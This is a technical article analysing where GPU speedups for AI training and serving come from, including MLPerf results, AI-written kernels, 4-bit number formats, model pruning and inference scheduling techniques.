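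Some exchanges between chips are hard to overlap with arithmetic. ResNet-50 normalizes its intermediate results using averages over a group of images. In a very large run, those images are spread across several GPUs, which must exchange averages partway through a layer before they can continue. For v3.0, NVIDIA wrote a kernel that cut this delay to less than a fifth. This made its largest ResNet-50 run 6% faster and its largest run of 3D U-Net, a medical imaging model, 1.5% faster.

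A chip can do other work while data travels, if any is ready. Experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different GPUs, so tokens must cross the network to reach them and return. NVIDIA's training framework, Megatron-Core, pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. This schedule initially created a lot of extra work for the host, so it depended on another improvement, recording the whole step as a graph, to remove that work. NVIDIA also gave communication priority on the GPU and postponed some gradient calculations so that more arithmetic could run during communication. Almost all of the communication then overlapped with arithmetic, for a gain of 8% on DeepSeek-V3.

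Even when communication is hidden, the kernels that move and add up data use the same SMs as the model. In v3.1, NVIDIA reduced this load with SHARP, a technology that lets network switches do part of the adding. For DLRMv2, NVIDIA reduced the communication itself by putting a full copy of each small lookup table on every GPU, which cut the traffic needed to fetch entries from other chips. Updates to the copies then had to be combined, so NVIDIA merged that exchange with one the model was already making.

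GPUs also wait for one another when their shares of the work are unequal. In NVIDIA's largest BERT run in v3.1, some GPUs had to wait at each step because others received more text sequences. Reordering the samples balanced the load and raised throughput by 6%. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA rebalanced the layers among groups of chips that work in sequence, which saved 4%, though part of that saving came from running one large multiplication in an 8-bit format.

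### Adding up the 17% on BERT

Between MLPerf v2.1 and v3.0, BERT training became 17% faster on a single server with eight H100s, and NVIDIA's post explains much of the gain. Preparing the next batch on the host while the GPUs processed the current one cut the time per step by 3%. Changes to cuBLAS gave a 5% gain.

Faster random number generation gave another 4%. BERT uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during training, so the attention kernel needs a random number for every score. NVIDIA's generator produces 128 random bits at a time. The new kernel splits them into sixteen 8-bit numbers instead of four 32-bit ones, and 8 bits are precise enough to decide whether to drop a value. The time spent generating random numbers had become noticeable only after fusion sped up the rest of attention.

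The three gains multiply to 1.03 × 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.125. Dividing 1.17 by 1.125 leaves 1.04, or about 4% for the items NVIDIA lists without separate figures: CUDA Graphs, which it could now use on eight GPUs, and fewer conversions between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

The 3% may not belong in this calculation, because NVIDIA presents the preprocessing change as a remedy for very large runs, and its v2.1 entry already had a similar overlap that added 2%. If the change did nothing for eight GPUs, the remainder grows to 1.17 / (1.04 × 1.05), or about 7%. Either way, the remainder is no larger than the typical noise in a comparison of two BERT scores, so it is weak evidence of how much the graphs helped. The baseline also matters because the v2.1 result was a preview of a new chip, when its software had the most room to improve.

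Other benchmarks in that round gained less per chip, and their itemized gains match the totals worse.

| Benchmark | Gain per H100, v2.1 to v3.0 | Individual gains NVIDIA reports |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17% | cuBLAS 5%, random numbers 4%, preprocessing 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | convolution kernels 5%; normalization 6% (largest run) |
| 3D U-Net | 8.2% | normalization 1.5% (largest run) |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.1% | whole-model graph over 30%; less host work on image labels almost 20% |

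The two Mask R-CNN optimizations would together give a speedup of about 1.56x if their gains multiplied, but the benchmark gained 6.1%. Scale may explain some of the difference, since NVIDIA ran this benchmark on up to 384 GPUs and doesn't say how many it used to measure each optimization. Both changes also reduce the load on the host, so their gains overlap.

Suppose the host needs 10 milliseconds to issue a training step and the GPU needs 9 to run it. If they work in parallel, a step takes 10 milliseconds. Saving 2 milliseconds on the host cuts the step to 9, an 11% speedup, because the GPU is then the limit. A second change that saves the host another 2 milliseconds would also give 11% on its own, but it adds nothing after the first. Multiplying the two speedups would predict 23%. Multiplying can also underestimate the combined speedup. Saving 2 milliseconds on the GPU alone doesn't shorten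 the step, but together with the first host change it cuts the step to 8 milliseconds, a 25% speedup.

When operations run strictly in sequence, the time saved on each adds up. *ScaleFold* (2024) reports that attention took 34% of each step when training AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and that layer normalization took 14%. Halving the time for attention alone would speed up training by 20%, and halving normalization alone by 7.5%. Halving both would speed it up by 32%, slightly more than the product of the two speedups. *ScaleFold* also reports that communication between chips took long enough to hide all of gradient clipping, the calculation that limits the size of the gradients, so a faster kernel for clipping would not have sped up training.

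Individual gains multiply to exactly the total speedup if engineers measure each one with all the earlier changes in place. NVIDIA may have measured its DeepSeek-V3 gains in roughly this way. The four it quantifies, including 5% from faster routing, multiply to 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.27. NVIDIA reports that throughput on the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU over three months, which is also a factor of 1.27. The close match is surprising because the new software also moved attention to an 8-bit format. NVIDIA gives no separate figure for that gain, and the other four leave almost no room for it.

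### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems now write some of these kernels. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that proposes programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

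Shorter development time may matter as much as faster kernels. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes production kernels for the company's recommendation models on NVIDIA, AMD and Meta's own chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each platform, while the agent needs hours. Its kernels are up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's defaults, a much weaker baseline than a tuned library. Having a kernel at all can also matter, because when an operation has none for Meta's accelerator, the company may have to run that part of the model on separate CPU servers. In one production model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the separate servers and at least 61 without them.

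Benchmark results for AI-written kernels vary, largely because the benchmarks set different standards. *AutoKernel* cites an agent that beat PyTorch's compiler on every problem in the first two levels of KernelBench, a popular test. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took 30 operations from real inference traffic and compared the results with the hardware's limits. Six frontier coding agents reached at most about 10% of those limits. In a case study from the same paper, a specialized agent with a library of expert knowledge matched or beat hand-tuned production kernels. The six agents therefore scored low partly because they lacked knowledge about the chips, and newer models may already do better.

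*LLM4LLM* (2026) measures the effect on whole models. Its agent profiles a running model, writes new kernels and keeps only those that help when run inside the model. Averaged over several model families, inference became 3.91 times as fast on the A100 and 6.98 times as fast on the H100. Gains that large probably reflect slow starting code as much as the new kernels.

The best documented comparison of kernel and whole-model speed from 2026 is for inference on a CPU, Amazon's Graviton4. In *KernelShift* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote 11 matrix-multiplication kernels that the inference program llama.cpp uses to run Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. Measured alone, the new kernels were 1.45 times as fast as the originals. In the full program, prompt processing became 1.30 times as fast with 16 threads and 1.35 to 1.39 times as fast with one to four, and the model's predictions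 were no worse. Most of the kernel speedup carried over because these kernels account for roughly 75–90% of prompt-processing time, as the figures imply. Each new kernel also has a simpler task than the originals, since it handles only one matrix shape.

An agent that optimizes only the kernel can miss much of the available gain. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote FlashAttention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell without NVIDIA's libraries, aiming to match existing kernels on the shapes that real serving software uses. Several of the decisive improvements were outside the kernels. One addressed a copy on the host that took about 38 microseconds per call, which would double the total time for a kernel that runs for 38 microseconds.

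## When a lower-precision format or a changed model counts as a software gain

Most of the improvements described so far don't change the model's number format. Software can also move a model to a format with fewer bits, which makes each multiplication faster but less exact. NVIDIA did this between MLPerf Training v5.0 and v5.1, and its GB200 systems trained the same language model about 1.4 times as fast. The change required 4-bit circuits that were already in the chips, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it was a software gain.

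### Why fewer bits run faster

Halving the bits per number halves the time it takes to move a matrix from memory or to another chip. It also speeds up the arithmetic, because circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the BF16 rate. With 4-bit numbers, the GB200 reaches four times the BF16 rate and the GB300 six times. NVIDIA puts the GB300's 4-bit peak at 15,000 TFLOP/s. These ratios imply the GB200 peaks at about 10,000 TFLOP/s in 4 bits, 5,000 in 8 bits and 2,500 in BF16.

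Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, however. The usual 4-bit format has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The numbers in a model span a much wider range, so software divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies the result by the same factor afterwards.

FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has three fraction bits and reaches 448, while E5M2 has two fraction bits and a wider range. A common recipe uses E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients in the backward pass. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a library for running the layers of language models, sets the scale factors and calls the FP8 kernels. Its simpler recipes use one factor for a whole matrix, which maps the largest value to the top of the range. "Current scaling" finds that value in the matrix itself, which takes an extra pass through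 the data. "Delayed scaling" avoids the extra pass by using the largest values from recent steps, but it can clip a value that suddenly grows.

A single scaling factor per matrix doesn't work well in 4 bits, because one very large number would make most of the others round to zero. MXFP4, an open standard that AMD uses, gives each block of 32 numbers its own 8-bit factor, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 factor that isn't limited to powers of two, plus one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. Counting the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5. NVFP4 weights therefore need about 3.6 times less memory than 16-bit weights and 1.8 times less than 8-bit ones, close to NVIDIA's rounded figures of 3.5 and 2.

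The fractional factor noticeably reduces the error. Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. MXFP4 has to divide it by 2 to fit it into the range, giving 3.5, which rounds to 3 or 4 and comes back as 6 or 8. NVFP4 can divide it by 1.125 (ignoring the matrix-wide factor), giving about 6.2, which rounds to 6 and comes back as 6.75.

### Keeping a 4-bit model accurate

Better scaling alone doesn't keep 4-bit training stable. When NVIDIA's engineers put every linear layer (a large multiplication by a weight matrix) into 4 bits, training diverged. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a recipe that avoids this for a 12-billion-parameter model. The recipe leaves 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. It also keeps attention, normalization and the embeddings in 16 or 32 bits, and the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

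The recipe also rounds gradients at random, because rounding to the nearest value can push many of them in the same direction. The odds are set to make the average correct, so 2.4 becomes 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%. A Hadamard transform then mixes each group of 16 numbers, spreading any extreme value over the whole group. The transform cancels out when the software applies it to both inputs of a multiplication. NVIDIA uses it only when calculating the gradients of the weights.

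The last step shares one scaling factor across each 16 by 16 square of weights, so that each weight has the same rounded value in both passes. With ordinary blocks, the two values would differ because the backward pass reads the weight matrix along its other dimension, and the gradients would belong to a slightly different model. Removing random rounding, the transform or the square blocks made the 12-billion-parameter model learn worse.

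AMD's conclusions partly contradict NVIDIA's. In *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) report that neither random rounding nor a randomized transform stabilized MXFP4 training, and that a fixed transform was essential. NVIDIA's randomized transform had helped its larger models. Both can be right, because the formats, models and lengths of training differ, but engineers evidently need to test a recipe again when they move it to another format.

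AMD trained Llama 3.1 8B entirely in MXFP4. AMD's other MLPerf model, Llama 2 70B, did not reach the quality target when fine-tuned that way, so the software keeps an FP8 copy of the weights in the host's memory and switches to it partway through the run. Engineers call this switch "healing." NVIDIA's v5.1 entries also used it, running the last few iterations in FP8.

### The GB200 from Training v5.0 to v5.1

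In June 2025, NVIDIA and its partners trained Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 for MLPerf Training v5.0, using GB200 NVL72 racks, which each contain 72 Blackwell GPUs. Five months later, in v5.1, NVIDIA used the 4-bit format NVFP4 for every language model in the suite. These were the first 4-bit training entries in MLPerf.

| Round | GPUs | Format | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 | 512 GB200 | FP8 | 121.09 |
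| v5.1 | 512 GB200 | NVFP4 | about 84 |
| v5.0 | 2,496 GB200 | FP8 | 27.33 |
| v5.1 | 2,560 GB200 | NVFP4 | 18.79 |
| v5.1 | 512 GB300 | NVFP4 | 64.6 |

The 84-minute figure comes from an NVIDIA chart showing 512 GB200s finishing 3.2 times as fast as 512 H100s, which NVIDIA had timed at 269.12 minutes. It agrees with NVIDIA's statement that going from 512 to 5,120 GPUs kept 85% of the ideal speedup. The larger run took 10 minutes, which implies about 85 minutes for the smaller one.

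The gain at 512 GPUs is therefore about 1.44 times. In the larger pair of runs, the time fell by a factor of 1.45, but the newer run used 2.6% more GPUs, so the gain per GPU was 1.42 times. The older run in that pair was a joint entry from CoreWeave, IBM and NVIDIA on a cluster that CoreWeave built, so the rest of the system may also have differed. Still, the two gains are nearly equal despite the very different scales, and both are far larger than MLPerf's noise.

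Comparisons with the GB300 also include a hardware change. NVIDIA says 512 GB300s using NVFP4 are 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s using FP8. Based on the times above, the new format and software make the GB200 1.44 times as fast, and the new chip multiplies that speed by a further 1.3.

NVIDIA credits the gain on the GB200 to NVFP4 and "general software enhancements." These include a fused kernel for encoding token positions and a data layout that avoids copying the inputs to attention. NVIDIA also reports that moving the multiplications within attention from BF16 to FP8 made training 5% faster, but this was on Llama 3.1 8B, a benchmark that was new in v5.1 and so has no earlier score.

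Runs outside MLPerf make it easier to estimate how much of a speedup comes from the format. NVIDIA's *Performance* page for its Megatron Bridge training software lists results for Llama 3.1 405B on 256 GB200s in both FP8 and NVFP4, with the same software release, 26.06. Each GPU processed 843 tokens per second in FP8 and 1,166 in NVFP4, a gain of 38%. An archived version of the page shows gains of 36% and 32% for two releases from earlier in 2026.

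If the format alone also gave a speedup of 1.32 to 1.38 times in v5.1, the other changes contributed a factor of about 1.03 to 1.07 to the total of 1.42. This is an estimate, because all three releases are newer than the MLPerf entries. The FP8 results support it. With the format unchanged, throughput on this well-tuned workload rose only 4%, from 813 to 843 tokens per second, between releases 25.11 and 26.06.

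### Why the gain is smaller than the peak

The GB200's 4-bit peak is twice its 8-bit peak, so a gain of 38% may look disappointing. Only some of the work moves to 4 bits, though. Suppose a model does 84% of its linear-layer arithmetic in FP4 and 16% in BF16, as NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter recipe roughly does. At the GB200's peak rates, the ideal speedup over doing all of it in FP8 is:

(1 / 5,000) / (0.84 / 10,000 + 0.16 / 2,500) = 1.35

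The 16% left in BF16 would take 43% of the time. The 405B runs gained slightly more than this, so they presumably kept a smaller share in BF16. They must also spend time on scaling, transforms and all the other operations that the format doesn't speed up.

Other models gain much less. On the same page, Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model from NVIDIA, ran only 3% faster in NVFP4 than in a block-scaled 8-bit format on 64 GB200s. AMD's MI355X gained 19% on Llama 2 70B fine-tuning and 13% on Llama 3.1 8B between Training v5.1 and v6.0, and Arunachalam and colleagues credit both new kernels and MXFP4. The peak ratio is therefore a poor predictor of a format's actual speedup.

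Switching to a lower-precision format also makes MFU fall even as training gets faster. In the 405B runs, the GB200 did 2,129 trillion useful operations per second in FP8, or 43% of its 8-bit peak, and 2,944 trillion in NVFP4, or 29% of its 4-bit peak. Training became 38% faster, but MFU fell by almost a third because the peak it is measured against doubled. The effect was larger on the GB300, whose 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. Training there became 35% faster while MFU fell from 53% to 24%.

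Some benchmarks divide by the BF16 peak in both cases, which would raise the GB200's MFU from 85% to 118%. MFU calculated this way rises in step with speed, but a figure above 100% can't measure how much of the chip is in use. Tokens per second is the safer measure for comparisons across formats.

### Two ways to classify the gain

One argument for calling this a software gain is that someone who owned GB200s in June 2025 could train faster in November without replacing any chips. NVIDIA describes the result as continued software improvement on Blackwell and says it also lowers the cost of training. Koparkar likewise says NVIDIA expects Vera Rubin to keep getting faster as its software improves. The engineering work was also substantial, because the 4-bit circuits were of little use for pretraining until engineers had a recipe that kept training stable.

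One argument against counting the FP4 speedup as a software gain is that buyers had already paid for the circuits behind it. FP4 throughput was a selling point of Blackwell from the beginning, and no update could bring the same gain to an H100, which has no 4-bit Tensor Core arithmetic. On this view, the software enabled a hardware feature that had shipped before anyone could train with it. Adding a software gain of 1.4 would count that feature twice if an analyst rates the GB200 by its 4-bit peak, but not if the analyst uses its BF16 peak.

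But the second argument would rule out every software gain, because every better kernel uses circuits that were already in the chip. FlashAttention-3, for example, sped up the H100 by using instructions that had been there since launch. A better kernel gets closer to the same peak speed and gives the same answer apart from small rounding differences. Switching to a lower-precision format such as NVFP4 raises the peak itself and changes the results because the arithmetic is coarser, so a claim about speed also needs evidence about quality.

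The buyer's reading is better for predicting how fast an existing cluster will run next year. A comparison of real speed with a chip's specification has to list the format separately, or readers can't tell whether the software used the chip better or just used a different part of it.

### How much the quality target guarantees

MLPerf provides some of the evidence about quality, because a 4-bit training run must reach the same target as an 8-bit run. If the lower precision slows learning, the extra steps add to the run's measured time. A recipe can also fail to reach the target, as AMD's did when it tried to fine-tune Llama 2 70B entirely in MXFP4.

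But the MLPerf runs are short. NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B in v5.0, and the Megatron Bridge measurements imply about 2.53 trillion operations per token for that model. At that speed, 512 GPUs running for 121 minutes can process about 2.9 billion tokens. NVIDIA's test with a 12-billion-parameter model used 10 trillion tokens, roughly 3,500 times as many.

In that longer test, the 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell near the end, a problem that a short run could miss. The two models were close on most tests of ability. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did better on a set of school math problems (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on two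 coding tests, by 2.5 and 3.2 points. NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the coding results, but it's hard to know with only one run per format.

Small differences in loss can take a lot of extra training to close. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% worse in NVFP4 and 2.5% worse in MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more training. At that rate, closing the gap between NVFP4 and BF16 with extra tokens would take more time than a 38% speedup saves.

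This is a rough calculation from one small model. A remedy that takes less compute is to switch to BF16 for the final phase of training, while the learning rate falls. This closes part of the gap, and most of the run can still use 4 bits. The slightly higher loss also had little visible effect on the test scores. Still, the calculation shows why tokens per second alone can't establish whether 4-bit training speeds up a real pretraining run.

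Other studies have tested 4-bit pretraining on a much smaller scale. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) trained models with 70 to 370 million parameters on at most 212 billion tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used 60 billion tokens and one server with eight Blackwell GPUs, and applied a correction to the 9% of channels most prone to extreme values. Tests of this size are useful for comparing recipes but less informative about errors that appear only in large models or late in training. NVIDIA found that some parts of its recipe made no difference in small models but helped in larger ones.

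The MLPerf result is therefore solid evidence that GB200s completed the benchmark 1.4 times as fast. The 12-billion-parameter test makes a similar gain plausible for long pretraining runs, but how much of the gain remains depends on the training recipe and on how much extra loss the developer will accept.

### A pruned model is a different workload

*Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Inference v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) describes removing whole layers from Llama 3.1 405B and running the rest on the MI355X. With 26 of the 126 layers removed, the model produced 1,942 tokens per second, up to 82% more than before. With 42 layers removed and some fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy, it produced 2,019, a gain of 90%.

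Removing 26 layers cuts the arithmetic by about 21%, which on its own would make the model only 1.26 times as fast. Much of the remaining gain probably came from freeing memory. In MXFP4, the full model takes about 215 GB of the MI355X's 288 GB. If one chip holds the whole model, that leaves 73 GB for the KV cache. Pruning raises this to about 117 GB and shrinks each token's cache entry by a fifth, so the chip can hold roughly twice as many tokens and process more requests together. AMD also tuned the serving software and the order of requests.

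Both pruned models kept at least 96% of the reference accuracy, which is good for a model missing a fifth or a third of its layers but below the 99% that MLPerf often requires in the closed division. The closed division also prohibits pruning, and AMD entered the models in the open division. By contrast, NVIDIA used NVFP4 in its Inference v5.1 entries and still met the accuracy targets.

Both methods change a model's output, but a 4-bit version still performs every operation of the original, with coarser numbers, while the pruned version skips a large part of the calculation. They also differ in which chips benefit. A model with fewer layers should run faster on an H100 or a TPU too, because it needs less arithmetic and memory, so its speedup is weak evidence of how much AMD's software had improved on the MI355X.

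### How to report the three gains

A report of a speedup on existing chips should give separate factors for changes to the software, the number format and the model, each measured with the other two held fixed. The term "software-only speedup" is best kept for results where the model and number format stay the same.

| Kind of gain | What must stay the same | Example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
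| Same-format | Chip, chip count, model, format | Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 256 GB200s, release 25.11 to 26.06 | 1.04 |
| Format | Chip, chip count, model, software release | The same model and chips in release 26.06, FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.38 |
| Model | Chip, chip count, format, software release | Llama 3.1 405B on the MI355X without 26 of its 126 layers | Up to 1.82 |

Anyone reporting a speedup from a lower-precision format should name both formats, list the parts of the model that stayed in higher precision, and give the length of the run behind any claim about quality. For a speedup from a changed model, they should say what the developer removed and how much accuracy was lost. If several things changed together and no run separates their effects, they should report the total speedup and name the changes. For example, per-GPU performance on the GB200 in v5.1 was 1.42 times that in v5.0, with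 FP8 replaced by NVFP4.

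## Where serving speedups come from: batching, scheduling and splitting the work

Serving means running a trained model to answer users' requests, and it leaves more room for software gains than training. The GB200's training speedup of about 1.4 times came mostly from a switch to 4-bit numbers. The best serving result for NVIDIA's GB300 on one language model improved by a factor of 2.77 in the six months between MLPerf Inference v5.1 and v6.0. The older entry already used 4-bit weights. Scheduling is part of the reason for the larger gain. Engineers know all of a training run's work in advance, but requests reach a server at unpredictable times, with prompts and answers of different lengths, and users expect a quick reply.

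### Two phases with different limits

Serving a request has two stages, processing the prompt ("prefill") and generating the answer ("decode"). Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode because each new token requires another read of the model's weights.

Users notice the two phases separately, because prefill and any time in a queue determine the time to first token, while decode determines the time per output token. MLPerf limits both. According to NVIDIA, the server test for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, allows at most 2 seconds for the first token and then requires at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user, or one token every 80 milliseconds.

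Decoding many requests together spreads the cost of reading the weights. But each request also has its own KV cache (the stored attention state), and the chip has to read that too:

time per step ≈ (weights + requests × KV cache per request) / memory bandwidth

Take Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Besides the 16 GB of weights, it needs about 131 KB of KV cache per token, so a 2,000-token conversation adds 0.26 GB. The formula gives these ideal speeds:

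| Requests at once | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 4.9 ms | 206 | 206 |
| 64 | 32.8 GB | 9.8 ms | 102 | 6,500 |
| 200 | 68.4 GB | 20.4 ms | 49 | 9,800 |

With 200 requests, the chip produces 48 times as many tokens as with one, but each user's text arrives at a quarter of the speed. Memory traffic is still the limit, because multiplying by the weights would take only about 3 of the 20 milliseconds. The gains shrink as the batch grows. Going from 64 requests to 200 raises total output by only 50%, since by then most of the memory traffic is KV cache, which the requests don't share.

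A response-time limit restricts the batch size and therefore the throughput. According to NVIDIA's *Speed Demon*, the interactive version of the Llama 2 70B test requires the first token 4.4 times as fast and output tokens five times as fast as the original server test. NVIDIA's best v5.1-era results per GPU were 12,701 tokens per second in the server test and 7,856 in the interactive one.

### Keeping the batch full

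The simplest way to serve requests in batches is to collect several, run them together and wait for the longest answer to finish. Suppose the answers are evenly spread between 0 and 1,000 tokens. The batch then takes about 1,000 steps, but the average request finishes after 500, so on average half the slots in the batch are empty.

Continuous batching, which NVIDIA calls in-flight batching, fills those places by removing finished requests and admitting waiting ones after every step. In this example, that would nearly double throughput, and new requests would start sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for a whole batch to end. NVIDIA already treated continuous batching as the traditional baseline in v5.1, so it probably explains little of the improvement since then.

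Admitting a new request causes a different problem, because the server has to process its prompt. An 8,000-token prompt for the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 trillion operations, which would take an H100 at least 130 milliseconds. If the server processes the whole prompt at once, the other 200 users wait more than six times as long as usual for their next token. Many servers instead cut the prompt into chunks and process one chunk alongside each decode step. The new user waits slightly longer for a first token, but everyone else's text keeps arriving steadily.

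Decode steps are also short enough that the host processor can delay them. NVIDIA reduced this delay in its v5.1 entries by using CUDA Graphs for decode-only steps.

### Managing the stored attention state

The KV cache takes up most of the memory that the weights leave free, so wasted cache space reduces the number of requests a chip can hold. The length of an answer can't be known in advance, so a simple server reserves space for the longest one it allows. If it reserves space for 8,000 tokens per conversation and the average conversation uses 2,000, three quarters of the reserved memory stays empty, and the H100 in the table has room for about 50 requests instead of 200.

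The usual remedy is to divide the cache into small blocks and allocate them as the text grows, as an operating system does with pages of memory. The blocks don't need to be adjacent, because the server keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. By the formula above, going from 50 requests to 200 raises throughput from about 5,800 to 9,800 tokens per second, a factor of 1.7. The gain is much less than fourfold because the chip now reads four times as much cache per step. Each user's text arrives more slowly, but fewer people have to queue.

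Storing the cache with fewer bits also helps. In v5.1, NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1's cache from BF16 to FP8, which halves the space per token. This gain comes from a change of format, though, and was already part of the v5.1 baseline.

A server can also avoid work by keeping the cache after an answer ends, because each new request in a conversation usually repeats everything said so far. Prefix caching reuses the stored state of any text that matches the start of an earlier request, so the server processes only the new part. Users get their first token sooner, and the chips have more computing capacity left for other requests. This matters most for AI agents, whose histories can become very long. NVIDIA (2026) examined the agent sessions in MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a newer serving benchmark, and found that the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000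 by the 300th.

The saving depends on sending the request to a GPU that can access the old cache. But that GPU may be busy, and recomputing the cache on an idle one might be faster. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests over many GPUs, therefore estimates how well each one could handle a request before choosing.

Even with reuse, reading a long history during decode still takes time. In the same benchmark, 48 GB300s served 48 simultaneous requests to the language model Kimi K3, an average of one per GPU, at about 56 tokens per second per user. Total throughput was about 46 tokens per second per GPU.

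### Separate chips for prompts and answers

Prefill and decode also suit different ways of splitting a model. Decode often benefits from spreading the weights over more chips, because each chip then reads less per step, but the extra communication can slow prefill. If the same chips run both, they have to use one layout for both.

Disaggregated serving processes prompts on one group of GPUs and generates answers on another, so long prompts no longer interrupt other users' answers. The first group sends the KV cache for each prompt to the second. Inside a rack, sending the 0.26 GB cache for a 2,000-token conversation over NVLink takes less than a millisecond.

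Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs makes response times steadier. It also raises throughput when a response limit applies, because the decode GPUs can run larger batches without missing the limit. The gain is smaller in an offline test, where no one is waiting. The operator has to choose how many GPUs each phase gets. If prompts suddenly become longer, the prefill group falls behind while some of the decode group sits idle.

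On the interactive Llama 3.1 405B test in v5.1, a GB200 NVL72 rack with disaggregated serving had nearly 1.5 times the throughput per GPU of a DGX B200 server with in-flight batching. NVIDIA credits disaggregation with a significant part of the gain but gives no separate figure for it. The comparison also includes a hardware change, since the rack connects 72 GPUs over NVLink and the server connects only eight.

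### Spreading experts over many chips

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1, each token uses only a few experts, but a batch of several hundred tokens uses nearly all of them, so the chips have to read nearly all the weights at every step.

DeepSeek-R1 takes about 380 GB at 4.5 bits per number. Split over eight GB300s, that is 47 GB per GPU, which takes about 6 milliseconds to read at the chip's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Split over all 72 GPUs in a rack, it is about 5 GB per GPU, which takes 0.7 milliseconds to read. NVIDIA calls this approach Wide Expert Parallel. It helps response time most, because reading weights takes most of the time when batches are small. It can also help throughput, since each GPU stores 42 GB less of the model and can use the space for KV cache. However, it requires more communication at every expert layer.

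Attention has to be split differently because DeepSeek-R1 stores one compressed attention state that all its heads share, so dividing the heads among GPUs would leave a full copy of the cache on each. NVIDIA instead assigned each GPU the attention work for different requests. The GPUs still have to exchange tokens at every expert layer, so one GPU with a long prompt can hold up all the others. If 71 GPUs each have one prompt to process and the 72nd has two of the same length, the whole group takes about as long as the 72nd.

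For v5.1, NVIDIA developed a balancing method that spreads prompts more evenly over the GPUs. The scheduler has to compromise between throughput and response time, because holding prompts back until every GPU has one would balance the load very well but delay the first tokens.

The cloud company Lambda and the Stevens Institute of Technology developed BLAZE, a method for routing tokens to experts. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* reports that BLAZE cut the time to first token by 31% for the slowest 1% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on eight B200s and without retraining the model. Lambda submitted the result in the open division. Sending tokens to different experts changes the calculation, so a gain of this kind may not be software-only.

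### Predicting several tokens at once

Decode is slow because each token depends on the one before it. But a chip can check several proposed tokens in one pass, as it does with the tokens in a prompt. In speculative decoding, a small model or an extra part of the main model predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them together, keeps those before the first wrong one, and replaces the wrong one with its own token. A correct implementation produces the same output as ordinary decoding, apart from rounding differences, or the same probabilities if the model samples tokens at random.

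Suppose each guess has a probability *a* of being right if all the earlier ones were. With three guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + a³

That is 2.95 tokens if *a* is 0.8 and 1.88 if it is 0.5. The actual speedup is smaller, because making and checking the guesses takes time.

NVIDIA used multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version of speculative decoding, to guess up to three extra tokens in its v6.0 entry for the new interactive DeepSeek-R1 test. That test requires output tokens five times as fast as the server test. Speculative decoding works best in small batches, where the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while weights load. In a large batch, wrong guesses can use arithmetic that other users' tokens need. The technique therefore mainly improves response time, although it also raises throughput if the response limit has forced the server to use small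 batches.

### The H100's inference record

The H100's first inference gains had little to do with these techniques, because most MLPerf workloads at the time, such as image classification, medical imaging and speech recognition, didn't generate long text. Tom's Hardware's *H100 AI Performance Improves by Up to 54 Percent With Software Optimizations* reports that the chip's scores rose from Inference v2.1, in September 2022, to v3.0, with gains ranging from 7% for recommendation to 54% for object detection.

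Tom's Hardware cautioned that the figures came only from the closed division, so they left out what Intel and other vendors could achieve by adapting the models to their hardware. It also noted that NVIDIA had published the figures itself, so they weren't an independent test. The closed-division restriction matters for ranking vendors, but it makes comparing the H100's results over time more reliable, because the work had to stay equivalent. NVIDIA's role matters more, because the company chose which comparisons to publicize, and the 54% is the largest of several gains over the chip's first submission.

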